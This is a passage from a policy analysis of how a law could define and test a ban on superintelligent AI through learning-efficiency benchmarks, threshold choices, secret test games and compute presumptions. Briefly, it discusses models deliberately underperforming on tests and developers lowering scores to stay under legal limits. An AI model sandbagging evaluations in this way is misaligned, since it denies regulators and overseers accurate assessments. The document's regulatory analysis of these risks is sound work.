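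Burden and colleagues also compared ways to combine the domain scores, and found that the choice made little difference for most current models. OpenAI's o1, for example, had an ordinary average of 5.33 and a stricter harmonic mean of 5.19. Fourati's corresponding figures for GPT-5 were much further apart, at 58% and 0%. The two studies used different scales and models, but they also tested different domains. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, which Burden and colleagues don't test, and leaving out a weak domain can make a model's abilities look more even than they are.

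The choice of threshold mattered more. Burden and colleagues don't recommend a number, but they suggest that 4.0 matches what experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. However, GPT-4o averages only 3.90 in their table and would fall below that threshold, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 would meet it with an average of 4.13.

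They would like to tie each level to human performance, so that only one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. Confirming the highest levels directly would take about 100,000 volunteers, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. If the levels were defined this way and the threshold stayed at 4.0, almost no human would count as general-purpose.

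### A moving line for the most advanced models

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, dealt with the stricter class. They combine scores on standard benchmarks, using a statistical method that finds the mix of scores that best captures the differences between models. In an example with four benchmarks, they multiply each result by a weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25. For an invented model, the calculation would look like this:

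| Benchmark | Weight | Model's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (science) | 3.27 | 50% | 1.64 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| MATH-level-5 (mathematics) | 2.30 | 60% | 1.38 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The products add up to 6.62, so the model scores about 1.37. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example of where a regulator might set the threshold. By that threshold, this model would have high-impact capabilities. They also suggest two further benchmarks, one on software repair and one on building machine-learning systems. None of the six benchmarks measures how quickly the tested model learns, including the last, which measures its skill at building systems that learn.

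To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would exempt a model after the first test if it scored below some level, such as 65% on MMLU-Pro. As with any required minimum, a developer could then exempt a model by making it worse at that one test. They hope companies would avoid this because a low score hurts their reputation, and they would also forbid training on the test questions to lower a score. Concern for reputation may be enough when a high score means more paperwork, but it would be a weak deterrent if a high score made the model illegal.

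Their rules would not suit a learning test well. They would make benchmarks public so that companies can test their own models, but developers could then practise on the public tasks, although a regulator could add hidden questions. They would also drop any benchmark on which the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. ARC-AGI-3 had apparently reached that point with the Provider Adapter by November 2026, about eight months after its launch, but not with the Standard harness.

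Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. The legal term refers to the *most advanced* models, so the threshold has to rise as models improve. A model could leave the class without changing, because newer ones had overtaken it. That makes sense for deciding which developers need the closest supervision, but in a ban it would make a forbidden system legal once somebody had built a better one.

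### Hawley and Blumenthal: learning as one human ability among many

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also called S. 2938, in September of that year. It defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

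- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended settings.
- It can match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, "including those related to decisionmaking, learning, and adaptive behaviors".
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might escape human control.

This definition includes learning in a performance test, but the wording leaves unclear whether an AI must match people in learning to qualify. Suppose there are 20 domains of human ability, and an AI matches people in 15 of them but not in learning. If "including" means that the AI must match people in learning, it is not a superintelligence under this definition. If learning is just one of the 20 domains that can count toward "most", the AI meets that part of the definition.

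The bill has no measure of learning, though a comparison with human learning efficiency would be a natural one. The third characteristic also overlaps with learning, since a system that updates its own weights in response to experience changes its functions. But the characteristic covers only changes that could plausibly get around human control.

Meeting the definition doesn't make a system illegal, so these questions have little practical effect. The duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Violations cost at least $1 million a day. The program would help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent and would propose responses, which could include nationalization.

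*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes the bill but notes that it would not by itself prevent superintelligence. The commentary also criticizes the bill for requiring disclosure only before deployment, not before training or internal use. The U.S. Senate text may cover a little more, because its definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. But it defines an advanced system as one that *was* trained above the limit, so a company could argue that it has no duties until training exceeds that limit.

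### Sanders and Casar: "easily be modified"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence permanently. They announced their plan on 3 September 2026 and on 23 September introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the full text of which is on Sanders's Senate website. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Employees at several AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a British proposal as well.

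Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, gives two definitions, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of people in a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Axios's early description had suggested that a system would have to meet two conditions at once.

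Neither definition mentions learning, but the phrase about modification comes close. It extends the ban from what a system can do now to what it could soon do, and accounting for those future abilities is also the main reason to measure learning. But the phrase doesn't specify who would make the modification. It could be a developer training the model further, a customer adding tools, or the system itself improving through practice.

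"Easily" could mean with little money, time, data or expertise. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings in the harness, which most people would call easy. The small model that Ding and colleagues trained on 55,000 worked solutions still fell far short of people on spatial puzzles, so matching them was evidently not easy for that model. Learning efficiency is a reasonable guide to how easily a system could improve through practice, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens when somebody gives the system a new tool.

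The phrase matters only if the performance test is strict enough to exclude unmodified current models. "A broad range" is a looser standard than "essentially all" in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and matching people is easier than outperforming them. Leading models such as GPT-6 Astra arguably already meet that standard.

The introduced version may be stricter. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes that version's first definition as a system that beats human performance in "most" domains or tasks. If that wording changed, the phrase about modification may have changed too. "Most" would leave more systems just below the threshold, so a rule about easy modification would matter a great deal.

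Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar emphasized the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a sign for regulators to watch for, which sounds less severe than a ban. Read broadly, self-modification includes what any system does when it keeps learning, even a spam filter that updates itself every night. A law would need a qualification like the one in S. 2938, which requires that the changes threaten human control.

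The different versions also show that the wording is still unsettled. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown. Roll Call reported that President Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A statute therefore could not safely rely on the word's everyday meaning.

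### Aguirre: learning added to expert performance

Anthony Aguirre heads the organization behind the Statement, and his definition of "full" AGI gives learning a clearer role, though it is not a legal text. In Keep the Future Human, he requires expert performance and the ability both to acquire new skills and to transfer abilities to new domains. A table in the same chapter describes the learning as "efficient", although his main definition doesn't.

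The learning requirement changes little because the performance requirement is so high. A system that already does nearly everything as well as the best experts has few human skills left to learn. The learning requirement would matter for a machine with a vast but fixed set of skills, which Aguirre would exclude from full AGI even if it outperformed every expert. That exclusion is a drawback for a ban, because such a machine could still be dangerous.

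Aguirre defines superintelligence as AI that goes beyond full AGI and far surpasses people in all domains, including large groups of experts working together. It might do so in quality, generality, speed or some other way, and he sets no separate level for learning. Adaptability matters more at the bottom of his scale, where a general-purpose system can adapt to various tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it for, while a narrow system can't transfer what it has learned.

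### Computing power sets the working limits

Several of these texts mention learning, but their practical limits mostly depend on something else:

| Text | Role of learning | What triggers duties or a ban |
|---|---|---|
| US defense act for 2019 | One way to count as AI | No ban or limit |
| EU AI Act | One factor in designating a model | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission |
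| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | One human ability to match | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Not named in the summary's definition | A ban based on performance or danger, and a pause from 10^25 operations |
| Draft treaty | One way to count as AI | Limits on training, chips and research |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Added to a performance test | Not a legal text |

A limit on computation can favor the efficient learning that a learning threshold would restrict. If two developers produce equally skilled models, the one with the more efficient training method needs fewer operations, so its model is more likely to stay below the limit.

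Burden and colleagues' results may include a model that falls below the European line but scores higher than one above it. They estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European line of 10^25. A 32-billion-parameter model, which would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach that line, averaged 4.40 on their scale after training partly on DeepSeek R1's answers, compared with 3.73 for Llama.

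The comparison makes the smaller model's training look more efficient than it was. The model in effect learned from DeepSeek R1, but its count leaves out the operations used to train R1. Even so, a law that counted only each model's own operations would regulate the less capable of the two.

The Commission could use Annex XIII to designate an efficient model that fell below the compute threshold. S. 2938 is less flexible. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the 10^26 limit, but only Congress could put it into effect. The bill would require the Secretary to recommend forms of oversight that keep up with improvements in "algorithmic efficiency", which is the closest it comes to regulating how well machines learn.

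### Limiting research into better learning

The treaty draft responds to the same problem by restricting research into more efficient AI algorithms. If treaty members capped the number of operations used for training, and researchers then found a method that needed a tenth as many, developers could stay under the cap while training a model that would previously have required ten times the limit. A cap on hardware has the same weakness. The draft covers clusters with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, but each attempt at a TasteVal research problem used only one H100.

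In Chollet's terms, this approach regulates the intelligent system (the training algorithm) rather than the skill program it produces. Regulators wouldn't have to measure a finished model's learning efficiency, but they would have to decide which research projects might improve learning efficiency. Much ordinary computer science research could.

The draft defines the "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, to include network designs, training algorithms, and ways of selecting or generating data, but it leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. That is a large omission for learning efficiency, because neither the Schema harness, which greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, nor the manuals in Bedi's experiment changed any parameters.

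The draft is stricter about systems that learn by updating their weights. It counts any process that optimizes an AI's parameters as a training run, including fine-tuning and self-play. If Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old learned on the job this way, its training total would keep growing as long as it worked. A similar system that kept its lessons in written notes would not add to its total, even if it learned just as fast.

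The draft treaty also relies little on its definition of superintelligence. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the treaty presumes that the developer is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to show that the developer exceeded a limit, which is more practical before a system exists than showing that it could destroy humanity.

### ARC Prize's advice to Washington

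The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the best-known learning tests, has advised the US government on AI policy, but not on where to set a legal limit. *ARC Prize Foundation Response* (Wagner, 2025), sent to the White House in March 2025, recommends that the United States lead on international AI standards, set up a federal center for benchmarking, and support independent testing organizations. The center would maintain benchmarks of practical abilities and of the ability to generalize, and would report to Congress and federal agencies.

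Wagner called ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark of how efficiently AI acquires new skills. This overstates what the test measures, because it doesn't record how many examples a solver needed. Her advice to test models on a variety of benchmarks doesn't depend on that claim, and it fits the evidence that no single test can replace all the others.

ARC Prize Foundation (2025) reported in July that all three recommendations were in the White House's AI Action Plan, which made several federal agencies responsible for improving AI evaluation. In the same statement, the foundation promoted ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency" and a proxy for general, human-like intelligence.

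Neither document proposes a ban or a score at which one should begin. Wagner presented benchmarks as a way to speed up American progress toward advanced AI. ARC Prize Foundation quotes its co-founder Knoop as saying that a lack of ideas is holding back progress toward AGI and that openness would help. The treaty draft would restrict research into some of those ideas. Both sides consider more efficient learning important, but a legislature that used ARC Prize's tests for a ban would be trying to stop the gains in efficiency that the tests were designed to encourage.

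## How could a statute set and apply the threshold?

A law that bans fast learners has to give companies, inspectors and judges a definition they can apply to a particular system. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, collected six requirements for such definitions from American and European law and from good drafting practice:

- They should not cover cases that need no regulation.
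- They should not leave out cases that do.
- They must be precise enough to show clearly whether a case falls under them.
- People without expert knowledge should be able to understand them.
- Applying them should take little effort and only information that is normally available.
- They should survive technical progress.

Courts can strike down a law that is too vague, so precision matters most for a ban that carries prison sentences. "Learns faster than people" is imprecise, and Schuett criticizes definitions that compare machines with human intelligence for the same reason. Vague wording also confuses the companies that must obey it. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) cites a survey in which 45% of start-ups said their systems met an early EU draft's definition of general-purpose AI and 13% weren't sure.

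Schuett advises lawmakers to drop the term "artificial intelligence" and name the techniques, uses or abilities that cause a risk. Learning efficiency is an ability, so a law could name it, but only a test can make it precise. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that each part of a definition should correspond to something inspectors can observe or documents can show. A test score fits that advice well, but it is not very flexible because it refers to one version of one test.

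### An illustrative clause

The following hypothetical clause is an attempt to turn "learns about twice as efficiently as people" into something an inspector could check.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> (1) No one may develop or operate an AI system that completes at least 90% of the levels in the Agency's secret test games and uses, on average, no more than half as many actions per level as the median person who completes the level.
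>
> (2) The Agency shall test each model with the most capable memory and tools that its developer uses or that anyone has made public.
>
> (3) A system is over the limit if the Agency's best estimate is that it meets both conditions in (1).
>
> (4) The Agency may replace the games, but only the legislature may change the numbers in (1).

Paragraph 2 determines whether the law measures a model alone or with its harness. Measuring only the product on sale would be a mistake, because customers can often get at the model underneath. Uuk and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3, whose users found prompts that gave them access to the rest of GPT-3's abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give each model a simple set of tools (a command line, Python and a file editor), because they only need to compare models. But a ban has to be based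 on the most that a model can do. The drawback is that a stranger could make a legal model illegal by publishing a better harness next month. The law could reduce that problem by fixing the list of harnesses on the day of the test and requiring a new test every year.

The task pool consists of games because no other kind of learning test has such a large set of comparable human results. A legislature that doubts that results on games predict how well a system learns other things could require several kinds of task, and the cost should be manageable. GPT-6 Astra's official runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,332 and $49,791, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a much lower limit of $1,000 to run a benchmark, but that limit suits a rule under which many companies test themselves. Human testing is also affordable. If each of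 ARC Prize's 486 participants came once for the basic fee of $115, the fees added up to about $56,000.

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the median person who completes the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. A median that included them would be closer to a typical person, but it often wouldn't exist. If four out of ten people finish a level, the median person failed, so there is no number of actions to compare with. On the public games, only 42% of attempts succeeded.

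The clause counts only actions, not thinking time, money or training data. It needs two numbers for the cut-off because an average over completed levels leaves out the levels a system failed. Neither number comes from evidence about danger. The clause also has a public agency run the tests and splits the power to make revisions, so that experts can replace games that no longer work as tests but can't quietly change the threshold.

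### GPT-6 Astra under the clause

In its run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the model must have finished nearly all of them. It used 48.3% as many actions per level as the human baseline. That is 1.7 percentage points below the clause's limit of half, so the clause would ban it. If the limit were a third, the model would be legal. It would also be legal if the clause counted dollars instead of actions, since that run cost about 25 times as much per game as a human participant.

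ARC Prize gives no such comparison of actions for the Standard harness. A law could use the official score instead, and then the result would depend on both the harness and the cut-off:

| Score that triggers the ban | Standard harness, low effort (17.5%) | Standard harness, maximum effort (62.7%) | Provider Adapter, high effort (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| 50% | Legal | Banned | Banned |
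| 80% | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| 100% | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The last row gives the strangest result, although its threshold of 100% looks the most natural because ARC Prize describes that score as matching people. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100%, would be illegal, while GPT-6 Astra, which scored a tenth of a point less, would stay legal. Both scores come from single runs.

The margin of error matters just as much for the clause's own limit. Suppose the 48.3% is an average over 55 games, and the model's results on individual games typically differ from it by 15 points. At 95% confidence, the choice of games alone means the true figure could be as high as 51.6%. GPT-6 Astra is banned under paragraph 3, which uses the best estimate. It would be legal if the Agency had to be 95% sure that a system was over the limit, and banned if the developer had to be 95% sure that its system was under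 the limit.

Aguilera Briones points out that false alarms are reasonable under a definition meant to trigger protective action early, but not under one meant to settle disputes. A ban has to do both, so a statute could set different standards of proof for different consequences. The Agency could refuse a license or order a pause based on the best estimate, while a criminal conviction would require near certainty.

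### When developers want low scores

ARC Prize wrote its rules for companies that want high scores as advertising. It tries to exclude systems specially prepared for the games from its official results. It supplies no tools, and it planned to stop a model that used five times as many actions as people did. These rules lower scores or keep high ones off the leaderboard. If a high score made a model illegal, the same rules would help developers stay under the limit.

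The clearest example is the exclusion of specially prepared systems. On the official leaderboard, it prevents a company from presenting practice as general ability. Under a ban, a company whose model scored 99% could argue that the result shouldn't count because the model had trained on thousands of similar games. In Chollet's terms, the company might be right, since such training can supply priors rather than learning ability. But the Agency could rarely tell which of the two had produced a score, so a ban would have to count prepared systems too. The ban would then cover some harmless puzzle programs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* recommends explicit exemptions for borderline cases, and a law could exempt systems that used very little computing power in training.

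A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, or its developer may make it do so, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. The law could therefore ban a system on a high score but still require tests for dangerous skills after a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if a regulator uses the method a company says it used and gets a much better result, the regulator's result should count. A ban could go further and use the best result from a fixed number of runs in every harness on the list. The number has to be set in advance, because the best of a hundred attempts would partly measure luck.

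Companies would also stop publishing useful findings. In July 2026 OpenAI explained which two settings had nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, because it wanted the higher score to count. Under a ban, it would have had a strong reason to keep those settings secret. The law would therefore have to require companies to hand over internal test results, and it would have to protect employees who report missing ones.

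### Parity and superintelligence

The official ARC-AGI-3 score is capped, so it can't show how far a system is beyond the human baseline, which is what a legislature would want to measure. *ARC-AGI-3* defends the cap on each level with an example in which people need 20 actions and an AI finds an exploit that takes two. Without a cap, that one level would outweigh the rest of the game in the score, so the cap makes sense for a leaderboard.

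The clause uses raw counts, which removes the cap, but efficiency is still limited because every level takes a minimum number of actions, even for a player who already knows the answer. If people need 20 actions and the shortest solution takes 12, no system can be more than 1.67 times as efficient as people on that level. GPT-6 Astra's average shows that many levels leave more room than this, but a limit of a fifth or a tenth of the human actions might be too low for any system to reach, in which case the ban would prohibit nothing.

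Subtracting the shortest solution would leave only the actions used to find out how the level works. In the example, people use eight actions to explore. An AI that finishes in 14 actions uses two to explore, so it explores four times as efficiently, even though its total is only 1.43 times better. The ratio is, however, unstable when the numbers are small, since an AI that finishes in 13 would count as eight times as efficient. Adding up exploratory actions over hundreds of levels before dividing would make the ratio more stable.

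Harder tasks would also raise the ceiling. The Agency could compare a system with teams of experts who have weeks to work, as TasteVal compares models with the best attempts of recruited researchers. This works only as long as some people can do the task. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* proposes measures that don't refer to a human population, in which capability depends on the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve. To use them, the Agency would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on human performance, such as the length of the shortest known solution. It would still have to decide which difficulty marks superintelligence, without human performance as a direct guide.

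Until such tests exist, a law based on ARC-AGI-3 would ban systems that learn these games as efficiently as people do. With the Provider Adapter, a cut-off of 95% would cover leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some supporters of a ban might welcome that, but few people would call all of these models superintelligent, and Schuett's requirements include following the natural use of language. A legislature that wants to ban human-level learners should say so in the law.

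### Secret tasks and fair notice

Developers can practise on any task they can see. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares results on public and hidden ("semi-private") puzzles from the first version of the test. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 39% of the public puzzles but only 17% of the hidden ones. GPT-4o fell from 9% to 5% and Claude 3.5 from 21% to 14%. The hidden puzzles may have been harder, which would explain part of these drops but not all of them, because a system by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the hidden one. Keeping tasks secret lets an examiner rule out practice on the test itself without guessing how much it helped. ARC Prize recognizes only scores on its hidden tasks as verified and has an academic panel validate its method.

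Criminal law's demand for clear rules weighs against keeping the test games secret. Schuett quotes a 1926 decision of the US Supreme Court against laws so vague that people "must necessarily guess" at their meaning. The EU's Court of Justice requires that individuals be able to "ascertain unequivocally" their rights and obligations. Unlike a driver, who can buy a breath tester and check before setting off, a developer can't check its model against games it isn't allowed to see.

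Keeping the test games secret makes it harder for developers to know whether a system is over the limit, but this problem is manageable. Professional exams also keep their questions secret, and they are widely accepted as fair because candidates know the syllabus, the format and the pass mark. The Agency could publish all three, along with practice games that it has shown to be about as hard as the secret ones. ARC Prize has not yet done this, because its documents give conflicting accounts of which games are harder. The law could also apply criminal penalties only to people who keep developing or operating a system after the Agency has reported that it is over the limit, so that no one goes to prison for failing to predict a test result.

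An appeal is more difficult. A company facing a ban will want to see the games, and it may have a good reason. ARC Prize itself discovered after launch that at least one level could punish a player for an unlucky early choice. But once the company's lawyers and engineers have seen the games, the Agency can't use them again. Three arrangements would limit the damage:

- An independent expert, bound to secrecy, could inspect the games for the court.
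- The company could ask for a second test on fresh games.
- The Agency could publish each set once it has retired it, so that outsiders can find mistakes.

New games take a lot of work to produce, even if the human testing is cheap. ARC Prize tried 414 candidates to get 135. The Agency would need several unused sets in reserve and would have to show that they were equally difficult. A judge couldn't settle that by trying the games, so courts would have to review whether the Agency had followed its published procedure, as they do with other technical evidence. Schuett similarly argues that courts could not run the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, every time they had to decide whether something was AI.

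The test would also be easier to keep secret if the Agency ran the model on its own computers. ARC Prize relies on companies' promises not to keep its semi-private games. Such promises may be enough for a leaderboard, but a ban would need stronger protection against leaks.

### Warning before a system exists

An inspector can test a system only after someone has trained it, and by then a banned system may already exist. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, it announced that people scored 100% and the leading AI scored 0.26%. Less than six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, so an annual review could have missed the entire rise.

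Scores also rose in large steps. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's went from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. If the law had banned systems above 50%, with a warning at 25%, OpenAI's models would have crossed the ban threshold without first triggering the warning. With better memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which would have triggered it, though the public games may differ in difficulty from the secret ones. This is another reason to test with the most capable harness.

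A lower warning line would give more time. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was roughly eightfold. To guarantee a warning before a jump of that size crossed a 50% limit, a legislature would have to set the line at about 6%. In July 2026, that would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then among the strongest models. The next step may be larger than eightfold, which would require an even lower line. The line would also catch many more models as ordinary ones improved.

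If a model crossed the warning line, its developer would have to submit to safety tests and get permission before training a successor, but should not face a ban. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes two triggers for European law, one for general capability and one for specific dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Cheap tests would come first, and only models above a set capability, or those meant for high-risk uses, would go through the expensive ones. Vanschoren stresses that a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk, and that a weaker one can still be dangerous. A learning test could replace the cheap first test.

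#### Tests during training

The Agency could also examine saved copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. If a checkpoint crossed the warning line, the developer would have to pause training until inspectors had studied it. But a checkpoint may learn much less efficiently than the finished model. A model usually learns to predict text first and to reason at length before answering later. In March 2026, models without the second stage still did poorly on even the first version of ARC-AGI, so a test between the two stages could give false reassurance. Inspectors could give each checkpoint a short, standard course of reasoning training before testing it, but this would cost more and still underestimate what the developer's own methods might achieve.

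Predicting a large model's learning efficiency from smaller models has a similar weakness. Uuk and colleagues discuss *emergence*, in which a model with 100 billion parameters can do something that a model of the same design with one billion cannot. They add that a system's creators may not know all of its abilities even after training. If learning efficiency can emerge this way, a large model may learn quickly even if the smaller ones before it learned slowly.

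#### A presumption based on computing power

A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use to train a model, so a law can apply a threshold based on that figure before training starts. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), regulators can use benchmarks to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities, but a model is also presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

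A ban could work the same way. The law would presume that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing is over the learning limit, and no one could train such a model without a license. To get one, the developer would have to show from smaller models and checkpoints that the finished system was likely to stay under the limit. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who knows most about the model. The learning test would then be used to justify an exception instead of to trigger the ban. Because an efficient training method can produce a fast learner with less computing than the set amount, the Agency would also need the power to review smaller models.

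#### Changes after the test

A system can change after it has passed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, found no objective line for when a modified model should count as a new one under European law. They suggest either comparing the two versions' answers and abilities directly, or using substitutes that are easier to measure, such as how much computing and data went into the change.

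The EU AI Act doesn't treat a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release as a substantial modification if the provider planned for the change and documented it in the first assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit in advance how far further training will change a model's behavior, and doubt that one will appear soon. The problem would be worst for the systems a learning threshold targets, since a fast learner is likely to change the most between tests. Regular retests, with an extra one after any large change, would be safer than relying on the provider's plan.

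### Who should write and revise the test?

A legislature could write a number into the statute, let an agency maintain a set of tests, or leave the decision to experts. A fixed number gives the clearest notice and keeps the choice with elected politicians, but it becomes outdated quickly. A law passed in April 2026 that banned any system scoring above 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would have set a threshold that looked strict and far off. By November, at least four leading models would have exceeded it with the Provider Adapter. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027, and a 50% score on that test will mean something different.

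The most direct proposal for an agency's test came from Moës in 2022, during the debate on the EU AI Act. As Uuk and colleagues report it, a system would count as general-purpose if it scored "above x%" on a standard EU test of generality, run by a European Benchmarking Institute. Moës left *x* open. The institute could replace the tasks in the test without a new law. Until the test existed, Moës suggested counting systems that could foreseeably do, say, ten or more tasks from an official list. This interim rule shows how much the institute would have to decide, because the result depends on how the list divides up work. One American list that Uuk and colleagues consider has 19,500 work tasks and counts recommending economic policies and advising on them as separate tasks, so a system could do ten tasks without being general.

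An expert panel could weigh game scores, research tests and signs of danger together, and would notice when a high score came from practice. The EU AI Act gives its scientific panel a limited role of this kind. The panel can alert the Commission to a model, but the Commission decides whether to classify it as having systemic risk. If a panel made the decision on its own, a developer could hardly predict it, which is a serious weakness if the penalty is prison.

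Aguilera Briones provides a set of audit questions for comparing such arrangements. They ask who wrote a definition, who has an interest in the result, who certifies it, who can check the decision or hear an appeal, and who may change the rule:

| Question | Number in the statute | Agency's tests | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Legislature, usually with somebody else's test | Agency, within limits in the statute | Panel |
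| Who has an interest? | The test's owner, and companies that lobby the legislature | A government that wants its own AI companies to win | Members with ties to AI companies or to campaigns for a ban |
| Who certifies? | Whoever runs the named test | Agency | Panel |
| Who can check? | Courts, easily | Courts can review the procedure, and other testers can repeat it | Courts, with difficulty |
| Who revises? | Legislature, but also the test's owner | Agency | Panel, case by case |

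A statute that names an outside test should name a dated version, because the test's owner can change the scoring. In April 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize made scoring changes that could double an AI's score on a level even though the AI was no faster. If a criminal law had referred simply to "the ARC-AGI-3 score", those changes would have changed who was breaking it.

Aguilera Briones rates Chollet's approach highly for having a concrete test and requiring breadth, but only moderately for stability, because scores on one version of ARC-AGI can't be compared with scores on the next. The audit also notes that ARC-AGI's makers keep substantial control over its design and revision. The 2025 competition organized by Chollet and colleagues listed "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals. It would be odd to let a group with that goal certify violations of a ban on superintelligence, although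 the goal doesn't make its measurements wrong and gives it good reason to measure progress honestly.

Moving the work to a government office would not remove the conflict of interest. Aguilera Briones warns that a state can take control of a definition and then hand it to an unaccountable ministry or a favored national company. Several testers would be harder to capture than one, and ARC Prize Foundation has itself called for a variety of independent evaluation organizations. If two of them kept separate secret games and both found a system over the limit, the result would be hard to dismiss as one examiner's mistake or bias. The law would also have to specify what happens when they disagree. One positive result could be enough to pause training, while a permanent ban could require both.

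Dividing the work seems better than using any of the three arrangements alone. The legislature would set the limit as a comparison with people, such as half the actions people need, because that is a political choice about risk. The Agency would choose and replace the games, and a panel of outside experts would check that each new set measures the same thing as the old one. The panel could test the same models and the same group of people on both sets. If GPT-6 Astra needed 48% of the human actions on the old games and 60% on the new ones, replacing the games would have changed the limit in practice, even if the statute's wording stayed the same. The Agency would then have to adjust the new set before using it or ask the legislature to approve a different limit. Either way, a change should apply only to future tests, so that nobody can choose the rule after seeing the score.
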